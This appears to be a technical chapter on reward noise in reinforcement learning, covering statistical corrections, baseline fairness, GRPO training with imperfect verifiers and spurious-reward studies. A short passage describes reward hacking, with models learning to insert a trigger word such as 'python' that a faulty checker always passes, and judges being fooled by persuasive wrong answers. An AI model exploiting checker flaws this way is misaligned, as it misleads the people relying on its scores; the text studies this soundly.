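The main experiment by Chen and colleagues has 48 settings. If two algorithms were equally good in all of them and the tests were independent, testing each setting at a 5% threshold would produce at least one false difference 91% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.001 here. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends either applying this correction to bootstrap intervals or controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among the differences a study reports.

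The usual way to control that rate is to sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the k-th one with 0.05 × k/48. The researcher finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this threshold, then counts that result and all those before it as significant. To pass, the tenth-smallest p-value, for example, must be below about 0.01. This method is less strict than Bonferroni and suits a study with many noise levels where a few false positives would do little harm.

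The clearest results from Chen and colleagues remain significant by a wide margin after either correction. On HalfCheetah with 10 intervals and ω = 0.5, GDRC leads PPO by about 7.5 standard errors. Under Gaussian noise, only one of the 12 comparisons between GDRC and plain PPO shows a gap larger than two standard errors, and in that one, Reacher at σ = 1, PPO is ahead. A Bonferroni correction for 12 tests would raise the threshold to about 2.9 standard errors, and none of the differences would be significant.

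### Fair baselines

More seeds make a comparison more precise, but they can't correct for a badly chosen baseline. The settings for standard algorithms usually come from tasks without added noise. Romoff and colleagues kept their baseline, A2C, at its default settings at every noise level. They did tune their reward predictor lightly, trying five learning rates on Pong and using the best one in all the Atari games.

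Small changes to a baseline can matter more than the noise does. When Henderson and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah, it scored 2,201 with a policy network of two 64-unit layers and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. They also compared three published implementations of TRPO with the same network size, and these scored 1,939, 834 and 205. PPO also has a setting that limits how far each update can move the policy. In *CRAX*, lowering this setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three algorithms on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a fourth algorithm that had been beating them.

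#### Tuning at each noise level

In a fair comparison, every algorithm gets the same number of tuning attempts, and the tuning covers the settings that affect how well it copes with noise. For PPO, these include the learning rate and the batch size, since a lower rate or a larger batch averages out more noise. If PPO with four times the default batch size matches a new method at σ = 0.4, the method may still be useful, but its advantage over default PPO is weak evidence that it handles noise in a new way.

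Researchers can tune once and keep the settings for all noise levels, or tune again at each level. Tuning once shows how an algorithm performs when the noise level is unknown. Tuning at each level shows how well it can perform when the level is known, but takes more computing time. Three learning rates, two batch sizes and five noise levels give 30 combinations per algorithm. With 10 seeds per combination and about 28 minutes per run, testing two algorithms would take about 280 hours on one processor, which is less than the 12 days needed to settle the single HalfCheetah comparison above.

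Whichever approach they use, researchers should rerun the chosen settings with new seeds, because the best score among several settings is usually partly due to luck.

#### Equal compute and network size

A reward predictor adds a second network, which takes time to train. In the timings from Chen and colleagues, GDRC takes 34 minutes per run, about 30% longer than PPO's 26. If experience is hard to collect, as on a real robot, it is fair to give both algorithms the same number of steps and ignore the difference in running time. If computing time is the limit, PPO should get about 30% more steps, which would reduce the noise in a simple average by about 12%. Even this small advantage could matter under Gaussian noise, where some of the differences between the algorithms are also small.

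The extra network could also help for reasons unrelated to noise. Romoff and colleagues' second baseline partly tests this, because it learns to predict rewards but doesn't replace the observed rewards with its predictions. On Hopper at σ = 0.4, plain PPO scored 844, this baseline 1,188 and full reward estimation 1,580. So nearly half of the apparent gain over plain PPO came from learning to predict rewards, without using the predictions to filter out noise. This baseline shares one network between its two tasks, so a stricter control would also match the total number of parameters.

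A baseline should also train on the same noisy rewards as the new method. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* compared five modified versions of GRPO with plain GRPO, training them all on the same half-noisy data. None of the modified versions did better than plain GRPO, and all five did worse than models trained on clean data. On a test of competition mathematics, the scores of both the modified versions and plain GRPO began to fall after 400 steps, while scores from training on clean data kept rising. Without the plain GRPO run, a reader could have thought the modified versions resisted noise because they improved early in training.

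## Noise injection in the training of language models

Language models that learn to solve maths problems or write code usually get their reward from a program called a checker, or verifier. The checker gives an answer 1 if it matches an answer key or passes a set of tests, and 0 if it doesn't. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The whole answer counts as one action, so every episode has one step. Answer keys contain mistakes and checkers misjudge answers, so researchers inject both kinds of error to see how much harm they do.

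### How GRPO turns marks into updates

Most of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has no critic. For each question the model writes a group of G answers, often 16, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, within PPO's limit on how far one update can go. If all 16 answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

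### Flipped marks

Take one right and one wrong answer from the same group. Suppose the checker fails a right answer with probability e₊ and passes a wrong one with probability e₋, independently for each answer. The two advantages differ only when the two noisy marks differ. The right answer comes out ahead with probability (1 − e₊)(1 − e₋) and behind with probability e₊e₋. Swapping the two marks doesn't change the group's standard deviation, so the expected gap between the advantages is

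[(1 − e₊)(1 − e₋) − e₊e₋] × E[1/std] = (1 − e₊ − e₋) × E[1/std]

where the average of 1/std covers the cases in which the two marks differ. That average is always positive. The gap therefore has the same sign as 1 − e₊ − e₋, the quantity J from earlier sections, and right answers keep their advantage as long as the two flip rates add up to less than 1.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes noise shrink the gap between right and wrong answers more on some questions than on others. If 20% of passes and 20% of failures are flipped, J is 0.6. In a large group where half the answers are right, the gap shrinks to 60% of its clean size. On a harder question, where only one answer in 16 is right, it shrinks to about 34%, because the false passes raise the standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.43.

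Flips also cause updates on questions that should produce none. If all 16 answers are wrong and the checker passes one of them, that answer gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, more than twice what a right answer got in the first example. At e₋ = 0.1, the checker passes at least one answer on 81% of questions where all 16 are wrong.

Unlike flipping individual marks, reversing every mark for a question together leaves a unanimous group unanimous, and in a mixed group it only changes the sign of the advantages. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a matching difference in results from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. When errors were shared by a whole group, at rates up to 15%, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

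### Gaussian noise on unanimous groups

Now add Gaussian noise to a group in which every answer has the same clean mark c. Each noisy reward is c + σz_i, where z_i is a standard Gaussian draw with mean z̄ over the group. The advantage is

A_i = (c + σz_i − c − σz̄) / (σ × std of z) = (z_i − z̄) / (std of z)

The noise level cancels, so a σ of 0.001 disturbs this group as much as a σ of 1, unless σ is comparable to the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The table gives the approximate size of the noise in the advantage for large groups.

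| σ | Half the answers right, GRPO | Unanimous group, GRPO | Any group, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |

If 40% of the questions in a batch have unanimous groups, those questions produce full-sized random updates even at σ = 0.001. The updates average to zero, so in principle they only slow learning, but σ barely predicts how much. A study that adds Gaussian noise to GRPO rewards needs to report the share of unanimous groups as well as σ.

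Dr. GRPO, a popular variant, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the noise in every group is proportional to σ, as in the last column. DAPO, another popular variant, discards groups whose answers all have the same reward. This solves the problem if the filter runs before the noise is added. If the noise is added first, no two rewards are exactly equal, so the filter discards nothing.

### Training on a wrong answer key

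Unlike random flips, a wrong answer key makes the same error each time a problem is used. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a key in *Spurious Rewards* by having the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve maths problems and keeping the answers that a checker marked wrong. A model trained on this key did surprisingly well.

Zhu and Kang, in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, looked at 20 of these "wrong" answers by hand and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. In other cases the checker didn't recognise an equivalent form. They then cleaned the whole set:

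1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem.
2. A symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list.
3. GPT-5 judged the answers that still looked wrong, to catch differences of format.
4. The researchers inspected samples of 100 judgements and revised the judge's instructions when they found errors.

The last sample contained no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3%. The procedure removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. It may have missed some right answers, because if their true share were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more only about 1% of the time. If it did miss some, the measured harm is an underestimate.

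Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for about 600 steps, with 64 questions per batch and 16 answers per question. They tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500 and on problems from two American competitions, AIME and AMC. Some of the competition problems came out after the base model's last update, so it can't have seen them in training. Compared with training on a clean answer key, training on a fully wrong one lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers in the key, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

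The model learned little from the wrong key, since rewarding it for putting its final answer in a box, right or wrong, worked as well or up to 5.6 points better. Training on the wrong key also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. The trained model beat the untrained one with one attempt per problem but scored up to 6.1 points lower with several. Its average training reward was still 149% higher than with the clean key, because the wrong key consisted of the model's own typical mistakes, which it could easily reproduce.

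#### Why the modified algorithms didn't help

Zhu and Kang tested five modifications of GRPO at 50% noise: Dr. GRPO, DAPO, TIS (which corrects for differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them), SAPO (which adapts the limit on each update) and PGFC (which corrects for known error rates). None consistently beat plain GRPO, and all five finished between 3.1 and 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a summary from the study's sponsor, reports that each lost more than 5 points on at least one test set.

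The effect of a wrong key on J may explain this. On a question with a wrong key, the checker fails every right answer, so e₊ is 1 and J is −e₋, which is negative whenever some wrong answers match the key. On a question with a correct key, J is 1. Half-noisy data therefore mixes questions that reward right answers with questions that reward wrong ones, and no single correction can suit both. Among the questions with wrong keys, DAPO's filter discards the harmless ones, where no answer matches the key, and keeps the harmful ones, where some answers do.

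GRPO's normalisation also cancels the reward correction, which subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by J. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scaling by J. Gupta and Joshi explain that Cai and colleagues, who proposed PGFC, avoid this by correcting after normalisation. Their method works on errors that fit its assumptions. When the checker wrongly failed answers because of their format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward.

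#### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes people had made. The task was to translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries. They took 600 training examples from a public data set called BIRD and found errors in 372, or 62%. One researcher corrected each example and another checked the correction. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected examples. Each model scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower when trained on the originals, and PGFC didn't reliably reduce the gap. With only 600 examples, the models had few correct ones to learn from, so the figures may not apply to larger data sets with the same error rate.

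### Results that suggest tolerance

Other studies report that models learn well from very noisy rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the reward for every answer. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Training failed when 50% of questions were reversed.

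Another of their experiments suggests that the model tolerates noise less well than this result implies. It ignored correctness and rewarded the model for using up to 40 phrases, such as "we know that", found in the answers of a well-trained model. Accuracy rose from 5% to a peak of 70.2%, then declined. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore possible without knowing which answers were right, and correct marking added only 5.6 points. Reversing the reward on 40% of the questions lost 3.8 of those points, or about two thirds. This fraction is rough, because a score on 500 problems has a sampling error of about 2 points and all three scores are the highest on their test curves. It is still a fairer measure of the harm than the drop from 75.9% to 72.0%.

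They also trained models on open-ended requests, using rewards from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Reward models with 85% and 75% accuracy gave similar results, with a net win rate of 4% for the more accurate one. Its net win rate was 25% against a reward model with 65% accuracy. These comparisons used 200 test requests, too few to distinguish a 4% lead from chance.

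The most surprising results come from Shao and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that carry little or no information about correctness:

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| True answer key | 29.1 |
| The model's own wrong answers as the key | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

With random rewards, J is 0 and every answer has an expected advantage of zero, so something else must explain the gain. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to the limit on how much each update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% and a token already has a probability of 0.9. A positive advantage can raise it all the way to 1, because the upper limit would be 1.08. A negative advantage stops having an effect once the probability falls to 0.72. Random updates therefore favour tokens that were already likely.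 According to the paper, the likely habits this model has from earlier training include useful ones.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once the kinds of noise are separated. Lv and colleagues reversed marks at random, so the average update over many questions still pointed in the right direction. Zhu and Kang used repeating errors, which averaging doesn't remove. They object that random reversal is a poor model of real checkers, which are mostly deterministic. That criticism of the noise is fair, but it doesn't make the result of the random test wrong.

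"Random" also has two meanings in this dispute. Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answer key, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Shao and colleagues assigned the rewards themselves at random. With a random key, almost no answer matches, so in most groups every answer gets the same reward and the model learns nothing, while the rare accidental match gets an advantage of up to 3.9. With random rewards, nearly every group contains both rewarded and unrewarded answers. The random key's failure therefore doesn't refute the 21.4-point gain from random rewards.

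Right answers in the "wrong" key explain some of the remaining difference, but probably not all of it. Training on the model's own wrong answers lowered the MATH-500 score by 5.0 points in the original study and by 9.0 after cleaning. In Zhu and Kang's results, the loss grows by roughly 0.9 points for each additional 10% of wrong entries. Removing the right answers, which made up 16.4% of the key, should therefore lower the score by about 1.5 more points, not 4. Differences in code or random variation between runs could account for the rest.

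#### The base model and the test set

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the MATH-500 problems during training. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculation problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) takes the same view and proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

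Memorised answers can't fully explain why random rewards help, however. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped where the base model was already good at the type of task, including some tasks outside maths, and failed where it was weak. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), coin-toss rewards raised the accuracy of a partly trained OLMo-2 model from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. This happened even when the training questions were strings of random tokens, provided the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Those questions had no answers to recall, so it is more likely that training made the model use a skill it already had.

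Researchers still dispute the role of the update limit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards the limit mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same paper finds the bias too small to carry a useful signal and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It is also unclear why fully random rewards helped in these studies but made training fail for Lv and colleagues, who used PPO with a critic and reversed the rewards for all answers to a question together.

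Low starting scores make all such gains look larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the untrained models' scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. If a model starts at 5% because its answers aren't in the format the checker requires, almost any reward that improves the formatting will seem to improve the model's maths.

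Even random flips can lower scores substantially with other models and settings. Lv and colleagues found Llama-3.1-8B much less tolerant of them than the Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Those runs had a fixed length, a penalty for moving away from the original model, and no limit on each update. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

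#### Errors the model can learn to trigger

The most harmful reward errors are those the model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker passed any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a correct checker. When the checker instead passed any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the model didn't learn to use it.

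The error rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of this. If 1% of the wrong answers contain the trigger, e₋ is 0.01 and J is close to 1. But those answers get high advantages, so the model writes more of them, and e₋ rises towards 1 as training continues. Gaussian noise and random flips can't test for this because they don't depend on what the model writes.

### Gaussian noise on a reward model

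*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark closer to the robot tests, adding Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to a reward model and scoring the results with the original model. The test involves no training, and the reward model is used while the text is being generated. At each step, the plain method scores the ten most likely next tokens with the reward model and picks the one with the best combination of likelihood and reward. The new method first passes the reward through an S-shaped curve, so that no single score can be extreme.

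The table shows average clean rewards for the model Qwen3-8B on two sets of prompts.

| | HH-RLHF prompts | SHP prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.76 | 2.95 |
| Plain method, clean reward | 3.23 | 3.26 |
| Plain method, noisy reward | 3.14 | 3.31 |
| Bounded method, clean reward | 3.33 | 3.40 |
| Bounded method, noisy reward | 3.31 | 3.40 |

The bounded method's scores barely changed with noise, which its designers take as evidence of robustness. But the plain method's scores didn't fall much either, and on the SHP prompts they were 0.05 higher with noise than without. Differences of that size may be chance, so the test was probably too mild to separate the methods. It also doesn't show how noise affects learning, because the noise acts directly on the choice of words, and a bad draw spoils one token without altering the model.

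### A noisy judge for computer-use agents

Tasks for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing rarely come with reference answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan used Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images, to judge from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent completed the task. They measured the judge's errors against human labels on a third of their tasks and trained agents with PPO on the rest.

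On Linux, their figures imply that the judge failed 52% of the successful attempts and passed 25% of the unsuccessful ones, so J was only 0.23. The correction from earlier sections, (r̃ − e₋)/J, turns a pass into about 3.3 and a fail into −1.1. These are the success rates of agents trained separately for each operating system:

| | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
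| Before training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's raw marks | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected marks | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Training on raw marks helped everywhere, even on Linux, as the theory predicts for a positive J. The average gain of 5.1 points from the correction is harder to explain. With one reward at the end of each task and fixed error rates, the correction subtracts one constant from the reward and multiplies the result by another, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if discounting is ignored. It also makes the rewards larger, by a factor of 4.4 on Linux, which can change the size of PPO's updates. A control with raw marks multiplied by the same factor would show whether the agents benefited from removing bias or just from a better reward scale. The study gives only one success rate for each set-up, so the gain could also be due to chance.

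### Clean scores when the checker errs

A simulated robot's clean reward is correct by definition, but a language model's "clean" reward comes from a checker that makes mistakes. One rule-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500. At that rate, a model that solves 80% of problems correctly would score about 72%. If training taught it to write answers in the form the checker accepts, its score would rise by about 8 points without any improvement in its maths. That rise is nearly as large as the drop Zhu and Kang measured with a completely wrong answer key.

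Using the same checker for training and scoring makes this worse, because the model has had thousands of steps to adapt to the checker's quirks. A separate, more careful grader helps, as does comparison with a model trained only on format. Zhu and Kang ran their SQL tests on an independently corrected test set. Of the 498 original examples, 161 had needed changes. Without those corrections, a model trained on human errors could have gained points by repeating the errors.

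Measuring the scoring checker's error rates once and adjusting for them isn't enough, because the rates can differ between models. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and the checker fails 10% of their right answers. If it passes 25% of the first model's wrong answers but 50% of the second's, because the second's are more persuasive, the models score 64% and 74%. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

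A reward model's score can also rise without the answers getting better. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that stronger guidance kept raising the reward model's score while GPT-4, as an outside judge, came to prefer the unguided answers. Scoring with the original reward model removes the injected noise from the result, but it can't reveal the reward model's own errors.

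## When training with noise beats training without it

Some studies report that agents trained with noisy rewards earned higher returns, measured without noise, than agents trained without it. If such gains are real, a noise benchmark measures the combined effect of the noise's harm and benefit, and an algorithm may look robust because the noise made up for a fault in its settings. In several published cases, though, the noise-free runs were probably unlucky or poorly tuned.

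### Ninety noise settings on simulated robots

Khraishi and Okhrati added noise to see whether it would improve training. They tested 15 kinds of noise, five of which affected the reward. They applied each kind at six rates, from 1% to 100% of steps or episodes, for a total of 90 settings. They trained PPO, SAC and TD3 for a million steps with CleanRL's defaults, using 10 seeds per setting for PPO and five each for SAC and TD3.

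The largest gain came from PPO on Walker2d. Multiplying 5% of the rewards by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 raised the clean return from 1,806 ± 1,207 to 3,425 ± 1,481 (± standard deviation across seeds). Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, but this is weaker evidence than it would be from a single planned comparison, because the result was the best of 90 settings. The table compares the best result on each of four tasks with the average of all 30 reward-noise settings.

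| PPO task | No noise | Average of 30 noisy settings | Best noisy setting | Settings that beat no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 1,806 ± 1,207 | 2,453 | 3,425 ± 1,481 | 28 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,686 ± 653 | 1,753 | 2,294 ± 966 | 19 |
| Hopper | 1,470 ± 786 | 1,170 | 1,878 ± 1,280 | 7 |
| Humanoid (a full-body robot) | 754 ± 256 | 666 | 779 ± 164 | 2 |

The best noisy setting beat training without noise on every task, even the two where noise lowered the average. Across the four tasks, 56 of the 120 noisy settings (47%) did better than training without noise.

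The Walker2d results look like what 30 equally good noise settings would produce. If the settings were equally good, chance would give their 10-run averages a standard deviation of about 460, and the best would typically be about 940 points above their mean. The actual standard deviation is 431, and the best average is 972 points above the mean. Picking the best setting can therefore account for about 970 points of the 1,619-point gain over the baseline. The other 650 points are the gap between the mean of the noisy settings and the baseline, which is only about 1.7 standard errors because the baseline averages just 10 runs.

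SAC's return on Humanoid was 4,072 ± 1,913 without noise and 5,430 ± 145 with noise of σ = 0.001 on 1% of steps. Noise that small changes the return of a 1,000-step episode by only about 0.003. One or two failed runs out of five would explain both the low baseline and its wide spread. Similar failures probably happened with noise too, since 8 of the 30 reward-noise settings had standard deviations above 1,000.

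Noise this small probably has the same effect as changing the random seed. A tiny change in one reward slightly alters the network, and eventually the robot takes a different action and reaches different states. The published example code also draws the noise from NumPy's shared random number generator, so switching the noise on can change other random choices. Noise with the same σ = 0.001 lowered TD3's return on all five tasks, by 34% on average, when applied to 10% of steps, but raised it on three of the five when applied to 5%. I doubt that either effect is real. Khraishi and Okhrati call their evidence initial and warn that the variation between runs makes firm conclusions difficult.

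### Hopper and CartPole

The Hopper result is harder to dismiss. PPO scored 2,123 without noise, but 2,702 ± 81 at σ = 1, 2,717 ± 110 at σ = 1.5 and 2,679 ± 127 at σ = 2 (± values are standard errors over 20 seeds). Chen and colleagues, who reported the result, suggest that mild noise helps PPO explore.

The noisy scores are close to one another, so the uncertainty is in the clean score, which has no published standard error. If the clean score also comes from 20 seeds, those runs would need a standard deviation of about 1,250 for the gap between the clean and noisy scores to be only two standard errors. That is over twice the spread of the noisy runs, though PPO's best Hopper setting in the previous study had a standard deviation of 1,280. The clean runs may have scored low by chance, but that is less likely here than on Walker2d.

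Even a real gap wouldn't show that the noise itself improved training. Reward estimation and GDRC also train PPO on altered rewards, and without noise they scored 2,689 and 2,754 on Hopper. Perhaps the errors in their predictions act like mild noise, or perhaps plain PPO had a problem on this task that almost any change to the rewards removed. On Walker2d and Reacher, Gaussian noise lowered PPO's score at every level.

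Wang and colleagues saw agents learn CartPole faster with slight noise than with the true rewards, in learning curves from 10 seeds. But these agents trained on surrogate rewards, which correct for the noise, so the result applies to noise combined with a correction. The researchers guess that this combination adds "implicit exploration".

Another possibility is that the correction changed the size of the rewards, because the agents had to estimate the flip rate. If the true rate is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.2, the correction turns an observed +1 into 1.5 and the average reward rises from 1 to 1.25. For DQN, this can have an effect similar to a higher learning rate. Repeating the runs with the correct flip rate would keep the noise but bring the average back to 1.

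### Noise on right-or-wrong marks

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) add noise to the rewards that language models get for their answers. They argue that small random differences let GRPO keep updating the model on questions where all the answers get the same reward. Their usual noise is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 times the full reward, or Gaussian with the same standard deviation. They train with four answers per question and use LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added weights.

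The table shows the percentage of correct answers after 9,000 steps for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, or for its image-reading version on Geometry3K. The last column is calculated by treating the test problems as independent samples. It leaves out variation between training runs, which the study does not report.

| Test set | Problems | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with noise | Gain | Standard error of gain |
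|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 84.9 | 89.1 | 90.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 5,003 | 39.0 | 48.0 | 52.6 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Geometry3K (diagrams) | 601 | 40.4 | 43.1 | 44.7 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Only the MATH gain is clearly larger than the sampling error. But the better of the two noise types also raised scores by 1.6 to 3.5 points with four other models and three other algorithms, so luck with the test questions probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The difference was larger early in training. After 1,000 steps on GSM8K, plain GRPO had reached 85.7% and both noisy versions about 89%.

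*Rate or Fate?* predicts that checker errors slow learning, but its theory predicts no change in speed from the noise in *ReDit*, which is too small to give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports smaller gains and warns against reading them as a benefit of noise. In one experiment, the researchers trained GLM4 9B to write code and reversed all the test results for a random 10% of answer groups. Over three seeds, its final score was 0.895, compared with 0.884 without noise. Using each run's best checkpoint instead, training without noise scored higher, at 0.905 compared with 0.900. On 198 science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 0.604 with 5% noise and 0.600 without, a difference of less than one question.

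### Explanations and how to test them

#### Exploration

Ma, Fu and colleagues make the fullest case that noise helps agents explore in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025). They add Gaussian noise to the rewards of PPO and SAC and reduce it steadily during training. They illustrate the idea with a maze that has a single reward in the far corner. Q-learning with clean rewards keeps repeating the same moves there, whereas random rewards keep changing which move looks best. *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested a similar idea with occasional random bonuses.

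Ma and colleagues show that one training step on noisy targets leaves a network's average output unchanged but raises the variance of its outputs by an amount proportional to α²σ², where α is the learning rate. They then argue that the agent's behaviour must vary more too, but this doesn't always follow. If noise raises the values of all the actions in a state equally, the outputs vary more between states but the agent's choices stay the same.

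According to the formula, reducing σ from 1 to 0.001 should make the effect a million times smaller. But for PPO on Walker2d, the average return over the six noise rates was 2,424 at σ = 1 and 2,219 at σ = 0.001, both well above the baseline. Exploration of this kind therefore can't explain the result at σ = 0.001.

A direct test would separate collecting experience from learning. Khraishi and Okhrati describe a method by Sun and colleagues in which one policy trains on noisy rewards and explores, while a second learns from the original rewards. If noise helps by improving exploration, the second policy should also beat the baseline.

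#### Flat reward regions

Wei and colleagues give a narrower explanation, that noise should help only where rewards are tied. Ties are probably common in their experiments, because a model that is right 85% of the time gets all four answers right on at least 52% of questions (0.85⁴).

In one experiment, a reward model gave continuous scores instead of right-or-wrong marks, and adding noise made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that noise helps by smoothing discrete rewards. If so, continuous scores, which rarely tie, should have produced the same fast start without noise. But accuracy after 1,000 steps was 85.0%, compared with about 89% for noisy right-or-wrong marks. This gap could be because the reward model was less accurate than the marks.

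Dynamic sampling, which avoids tied groups, didn't help either. It reached 85.2% after 1,000 steps and 88.0% at the end, below plain GRPO in the main results. (The table for this comparison gives GRPO a lower score, but that row repeats the reward model's figures at every step, which suggests a copying error.)

On GSM8K, noise may also help by masking tiny differences in the format rewards, one of which subtracts 0.001 for each extra character after the answer. Without noise, if all four answers are right and differ only in this penalty, GRPO's rescaling turns a difference of 0.001 into a full-sized advantage.

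To test the flat-region explanation, one set of runs could add noise only to groups in which every answer has the same correctness mark, and another set only to mixed groups. Repeating both sets without the format rewards would show whether the noise helped only by masking those rewards.

#### Regularisation of the value function

Noise may also stop the critic from overfitting its training data. If so, the critic's error should rise on that data and fall on new episodes. The gain should remain if only the critic gets noisy rewards and disappear if only the actor does. A standard remedy for overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights, should work about as well. This explanation can't apply to *ReDit*, which uses GRPO, a method with no critic.

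#### A changed learning rate

Noise can make useful updates smaller or larger. PPO usually normalises advantages, so noise shrinks the useful part of each update, which helps if the default learning rate is too high. With GRPO, noise adds full-sized updates on tied groups, where every answer has the same reward before noise is added. Plain GRPO gained less than a point in its first 1,000 steps on GSM8K, so its learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ may have been too low.

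If this is the cause, a noise-free run with a better learning rate should do as well as the noisy one. A stricter test is to record the size of every update in a noisy run and rescale the updates of a noise-free run to match. If the noise-free run still does worse, the random direction of the noisy updates must matter, not only their size.

#### Chance

If a gain comes from luck, it should shrink when researchers rerun the best setting and the baseline on new seeds. For PPO on Walker2d, running each on 11 new seeds would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1,619 points. If the true gain is only the 650 points that remain after allowing for the selection of the best setting, each would need about 68 seeds for the same chance.

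A placebo version of the wrapper, which draws the random numbers as usual but returns the clean reward, would also help. Its rewards are identical to the baseline's, so any average gain over the baseline must come from luck in the baseline runs.

### Reading a curve that rises first

With independent Gaussian noise, the best achievable performance can't improve as the noise increases. An agent that receives rewards with σ = 0.3 can add its own noise with σ = 0.4, which brings the total to √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. It can therefore learn anything at σ = 0.3 that it could learn at 0.5, and the same reasoning applies to clean rewards. If measured performance improves with more noise, either the difference is due to chance or the algorithm could have had better settings at the lower noise level, and the zero-noise baseline is the first thing to check.

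In *ReDit*, final accuracy on GSM8K rose from 89.1% without noise to 90.5% with the usual amount of Gaussian noise, then fell to 89.0% at ten times that amount. The heaviest noise lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points compared with no noise, which would suggest that GRPO tolerates it almost fully, but by 1.5 points compared with the peak. The 1.5-point figure is probably somewhat too high because the peak is the best of several noisy scores.

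A low baseline can even make harmful noise look helpful. Suppose PPO can reach 2,700 on Hopper with clean rewards and good settings, and heavy noise lowers this to 2,200. The noisy score is still 4% above the published baseline of 2,123, so the noise appears to help, although it lowered the score by 19%.
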